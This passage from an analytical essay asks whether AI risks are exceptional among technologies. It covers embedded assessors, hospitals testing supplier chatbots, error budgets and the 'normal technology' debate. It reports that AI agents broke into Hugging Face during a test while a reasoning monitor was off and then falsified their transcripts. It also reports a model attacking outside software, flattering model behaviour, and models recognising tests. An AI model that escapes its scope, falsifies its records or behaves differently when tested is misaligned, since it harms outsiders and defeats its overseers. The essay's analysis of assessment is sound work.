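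A summary still contains only what the company has noticed and chosen to include. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposed placing independent assessors inside companies, with about as much access to systems, staff and documents as an employee has. The assessors would examine at least how the company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to raise urgent problems.

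An assessor embedded at OpenAI could have noticed before the Hugging Face break-in that the company's monitor of the model's written reasoning was not running. Sending the model test questions from outside could not have revealed this.

Chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments, and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is an early example, though it lasts only six weeks. Assessors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and the company can stop their criticism by ending the arrangement. A legal right of access would protect them better than an invitation. Even with that right, they could report that a model was poorly monitored but could not explain the model itself.

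### Assessing a model that belongs to someone else

Most organisations that use language models did not make them. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot can send it questions but cannot inspect its weights or training data. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may also change the model without notice, which undermines any safety case the hospital has written for the old version.

EU law gives such buyers some help by requiring developers to provide companies that build on their models with enough information for a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do, though not of how they work. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find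 the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Unlike the developer, the hospital knows what it wants the chatbot to do. It can write a narrow claim, such as that the chatbot gives safe answers to adults' questions about 50 common medicines, and collect 1,000 real questions to test it. It should keep these questions private to keep them out of the supplier's training data, and repeat the test after every update.

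Suppose the old version gave 20 unsafe answers and the new one gives 28. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, a difference of 8 could easily be chance. But the hospital asked the same questions both times, and can see that the new version got 10 questions wrong that the old one had got right, and corrected only 2. If the update had made the chatbot no worse, each of these 12 changes would be as likely to be an improvement as a mistake. The chance of 10 or more mistakes would be:

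(66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 1.9%

The hospital therefore has good reason to suspect that the update made the chatbot worse, and its pharmacists can read the 10 new mistakes to see whether they have something in common. If the model's answers are partly random, the pharmacists should ask each question several times before and after the update to avoid mistaking random variation for a change. Checking 1,000 answers at a minute each takes about 17 hours, which is practical for a monthly update but not for a daily one.

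This works only if the hospital knows about the update. Its contract should require the supplier to name the exact version in use, give notice of changes, report incidents at other customers, and keep the old version available while the pharmacists test the new one. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It can still ask the chatbot the same few dozen questions every day to detect unannounced changes, and keep enough pharmacists to answer patients if it has to switch the chatbot off.

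## Is AI really an exception among technologies?

The European Union and California wrote new laws for the most capable models, while the OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of bank risk. Which approach makes sense depends partly on whether AI is unlike earlier technologies. In 2021 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for AI risk. Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, in *Response to "Request for Information"*, urged NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of those of other digital technologies. This presumption would hold until someone produced enough evidence against it, so people who want separate rules for AI would have to show why the old ones can't be fixed.

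### What would rebut the presumption?

When AI exposes a gap in a law or standard, Grotto and colleagues want people to fix the gap first, ideally in a way that also helps them manage other software. They support writing a new law or standard only if this "proves intractable". They thought the EU's draft AI Act had skipped these steps. For example, it required training data to be "free of errors and complete" but gave developers little practical guidance and hardly mentioned existing European laws on data protection and security.

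Some of AI's risks have precedents, as Grotto pointed out in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). Credit scores could disadvantage people because of their race long before lenders used AI, and courts already had rules on liability for automated systems. Weaknesses in machine-learning models are a harder case, according to the same article. Security staff normally catalogue each flaw in a program, rate its severity and install a patch, but a model's weakness can be inherent in how it learned its task, so there may be no separate flaw to patch. Grotto and colleagues also identified opacity as a possible exception, because the problem of explainability might require new methods.

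NIST took a middle position. In an early paper on the framework, it wrote that managing AI risk involves processes similar to those in other disciplines but presents "unique challenges". In the finished framework, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it described AI risks as "in many ways unique" compared with those of traditional software.

The presumption compares AI with other digital technologies, so it isn't enough to show that a chatbot is harder to assess than a lawn mower, since the same is true of ordinary software. But Grotto and colleagues do not define "intractable", so opponents of new rules could always ask for more time to repair the old ones. A usable version of the test would require evidence that a step of risk assessment fails on AI, that ordinary software does not cause the same failure, and that serious attempts to repair the step have not worked.

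### Engineers who knew

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the technologies behind several famous disasters and concludes that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". It argues that before these disasters, people usually knew about the hazards, but their organisations failed to act.

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at low temperatures, but managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to go ahead. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was evidence enough. It worked differently in the 737, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s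 while operators and regulators, overconfident in its design, discounted the incidents.

Some AI failures fit this pattern closely. Boeing's argument resembles a developer's claim that a model is safe in a new setting because it did well in an old one. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after expert testers had said it felt slightly off, and the monitor that would have warned the company about the Hugging Face break-in was not running. OpenAI could have prevented or limited both failures without understanding any model's weights. An assessor's questions about whether staff can report bad news and whether anyone can delay a launch apply equally well to rockets and chatbots.

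One problem with this evidence is that Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters and looked back for warnings. Large organisations produce many warnings, and most do not precede a disaster. Suppose that engineers raise a serious warning before 90% of disasters, but also before 60% of projects that turn out well, and that 1 project in 1,000 ends in disaster. The chance of disaster after a warning is:

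(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000

Investigators could then find a warning before almost every disaster, although the warnings had told managers very little. This does not excuse NASA, because engineers had named a specific part and danger. The physicist Richard Feynman later showed at a televised hearing what cold does to the rubber. A tester who thinks something is slightly wrong with a language model can seldom point to a part or propose such a simple experiment.

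### A fault that nobody could have known

Kroll and colleagues also describe failures that nobody seems to have predicted. On one space shuttle flight, a crack in a sensor circuit made a diode behave like a capacitor, and the control computers then got different readings from the same sensors. Engineers could explain this afterwards with ordinary physics and look for other circuits with the same weakness. By contrast, if a screening network stops recognising one kind of tumour, its developer can retrain it on more examples but may never learn what the network had relied on, or whether it has a similar weakness with other kinds.

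Kroll and colleagues regard unexpected behaviour as normal for complex, poorly understood systems, including databases and operating systems. They are right that such behaviour doesn't prove a technology is exceptional. Whether engineers can explain a failure afterwards is better evidence, since engineers who can explain one failure can also correct similar ones.

People can often guard against a hazard without knowing what fault will cause it, for example by re-reading a sample of scans or switching to a simpler controller when a tank gets too hot. This works if somebody has thought of the hazard and there is a reliable sign of trouble. It works much less well for a model that might secretly damage an organisation's work, because people can name that hazard but have no reliable way to detect it. They would also need to know how likely the damage is before they could decide how much protection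 is justified.

Kroll and colleagues concede that an absence of problems never proves safety, and they leave open whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that people specify through examples instead of procedures. They also set aside hypothetical future systems, so their argument cannot settle a dispute about what those systems might do. Their cases give good reason to expect AI companies to ignore some known hazards, but no reason to expect that someone will always know about a hazard.

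### Has anyone made something they could not explain before?

Amodei calls AI developers' ignorance of their own products "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compares training a model to growing a plant: people choose the species, water and trellis but cannot predict or fully explain the plant's exact shape. In a footnote he grants that people understand many other things only in principle, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain.

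Few of these are products, but there are better counterexamples. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and farmers bred better wheat without knowing about genes. Doctors still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. If Amodei means only that makers have always understood how their products work until now, he is wrong.

The claim that AI is an exception is more convincing when it rests on a combination of traits. It is hard to find an earlier product that was so poorly understood, had so many uses and gained new abilities so quickly. Early brewers could not explain yeast, but they had watched it do the same few things for generations. A new language model can do things that its predecessor could not, and its developer discovers many of them by testing the finished model.

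Amodei also attributes many of AI's risks to opacity. He makes a good case that this is true of deception, because a developer who could read a model's aims would not have to infer them from behaviour that might be meant to mislead. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world situations. OpenAI's agents later falsified parts of their own transcripts around the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

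His case is weaker for misuse. He suggests that developers who could see inside a model might find and block every trick that gets past its safeguards. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A criminal can ask for a summary of someone's public profile, then for a persuasive email. Each request is innocent by itself, and only the criminal's own program combines them. A developer who understood every weight could not tell from such a request whether the email was for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

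### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known argument for treating AI like other technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations change slowly and take particular care with dangerous uses.

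This caution is supposed to expose dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any system that takes commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests". They describe deception by a model as an important but ordinary engineering problem.

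The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, giving the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok's developers told it to avoid political correctness and released the update without adequate testing. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The developers briefly withdrew it, and millions of people then went on using it for factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody had put Grok in charge of anything important. Their essay also mentions obvious faults that developers missed, such as the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in conversations longer than its makers had expected. But their prediction depends on companies doing the earlier tests, and Grok's developers apparently did not do enough.

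Another difficulty is that testing an AI system can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack strangers' software during another. Both failed an early test, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Tests of other technologies can also be dangerous, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. Like a reactor's operators, an AI developer can assess the risk of a test before running it.

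The two sides also disagree about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many organisations still use simple statistical methods to make decisions about people. The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital may therefore spend months approving a sepsis tool while its doctors ask a chatbot about the same patients. The doctors can avoid the approval process because a chatbot is easy to use and needs no installation, not because it is opaque.

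### Is a speculative risk still a risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong aims a speculative risk, because nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research might settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how the future will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that people who forecast nuclear war also argue about unknown facts. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

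The reply is persuasive. A hidden fault in a cancer-screening tool could also count as speculative under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, since it may not exist and an investigation might settle whether it does. Hospitals would still be sensible to guard against it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty and prepare for surprises rather than ignore such risks, although they object to basing policy on calculations that use guessed probabilities. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and calls the pair "maybe 75% allies".

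The positions have since moved closer on one point. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change, and they want society's resilience to become a central defence.

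Kapoor and his co-authors also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents, though AI has improved rapidly on research tasks whose answers are easy to check. The AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Both groups therefore agree that this development could make AI exceptional, but not on how soon or how abruptly it will come. The danger for assessors would be that a model became obsolete before they had finished testing it.

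### Five features and their precedents

Much of the dispute concerns a handful of features that people describe as new:

| Feature | Nearest precedent | Does opacity cause it? | Step it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, not designed | Selectively bred crops and yeast | No, training causes the opacity, though some trained models are readable | Calculating likelihood from the parts |
| No fixed use | Spreadsheets and personal computers | No | Setting the scope and finding hazards |
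| Reacts to testing | Volkswagen's diesel cars | No, but it makes the reaction harder to find | Estimating likelihood from tests |
| Copies fail together | A faulty security update that stopped computers around the world in 2024 | No, but it hides the shared cause | Estimating how bad the worst case is |
| Changes often | Large websites | No, but it makes the effects of a change harder to predict | Deciding whether old evidence still applies |

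A precedent is useful if its remedy also works for AI. Kroll and colleagues propose one for frequent change. Large technology companies keep constantly changing websites running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a site must work 99.9% of the time, its "error budget" for 30 days is:

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

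Once the site has been down for longer than that, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company's culture discourages this, and an investigation must follow.

A chatbot's developer could set a budget of 1 dangerous answer in 100,000. But everyone notices when a website stops working, while many dangerous answers go unreported, so the developer would have to check a sample. Suppose staff read 10,000 answers a month and the true rate is ten times the budget, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that they find no dangerous answers that month is:

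(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The remedy therefore works well for failures people can see and much less well for rare, hidden ones.

Every feature in the table has a precedent, but the combination may not. When assessors lack one kind of evidence, they normally use another. Engineers can't test aircraft software for a billion hours, so inspectors examine how it was designed and written. Nobody can fully explain how lithium works, so doctors rely on trials of a narrow use. The best argument for treating a general-purpose model as an exception is that it is both opaque and broad, so inspectors can't read its design and trials can't cover its range of uses.

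### Do the findings of 2026 meet the test?

Some recent evidence supports the presumption. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and other groups told NIST about the security of AI agents. They agreed that the agency's existing standard for digital identity was the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited permissions that could be cancelled almost instantly. Grotto and colleagues recommended this kind of repair. European aviation officials and the FDA have also adapted existing procedures to neural networks with narrow tasks.

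Models' ability to recognise tests is harder to deal with. Replaying real conversations works well for detecting fairly common misbehaviour, much as measuring exhaust on ordinary roads did for Volkswagen's cars. It works less well for catastrophic actions, because testers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to carry one out.

No one can yet reliably estimate how likely a black-box AI system is to fail in a rare, severe way. Testing has the same limits for ordinary software, so those limits alone don't make AI an exception. AI differs because assessors can't fall back on evidence from its design, as they usually can with ordinary software. Interpretability tools cannot yet replace that evidence, and models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute for it.

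Archer (2026) argues in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the break-in at Hugging Face shows how limited AI models still are, while others see it as proof that AI is a new kind of danger. He says a truly general intelligence would stop to question an absurd plan, whereas a language model only continues the story that its instructions began. The break-in does the same harm to Hugging Face under either explanation, but which one is right matters for forecasting. More general models might be safer if Archer is right, but better at doing harm if he is wrong. Researchers cannot yet settle this by looking inside the models, so an assessor has to allow for both possibilities.

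The presumption that existing risk-assessment methods are adequate still holds for a retinal scanner or a sign detector with fixed weights. For the most capable general-purpose models, the evidence is strong enough to reverse the burden of proof on rare, severe failures, so a developer who considers the existing methods adequate has to show how they produce an estimate. The evidence does not prove that repairing those methods is intractable, because researchers have been trying for only a few years. Grotto and colleagues' strict rule would delay new standards until there was such proof, but the clearest proof might be an accident that the standards were meant to prevent.
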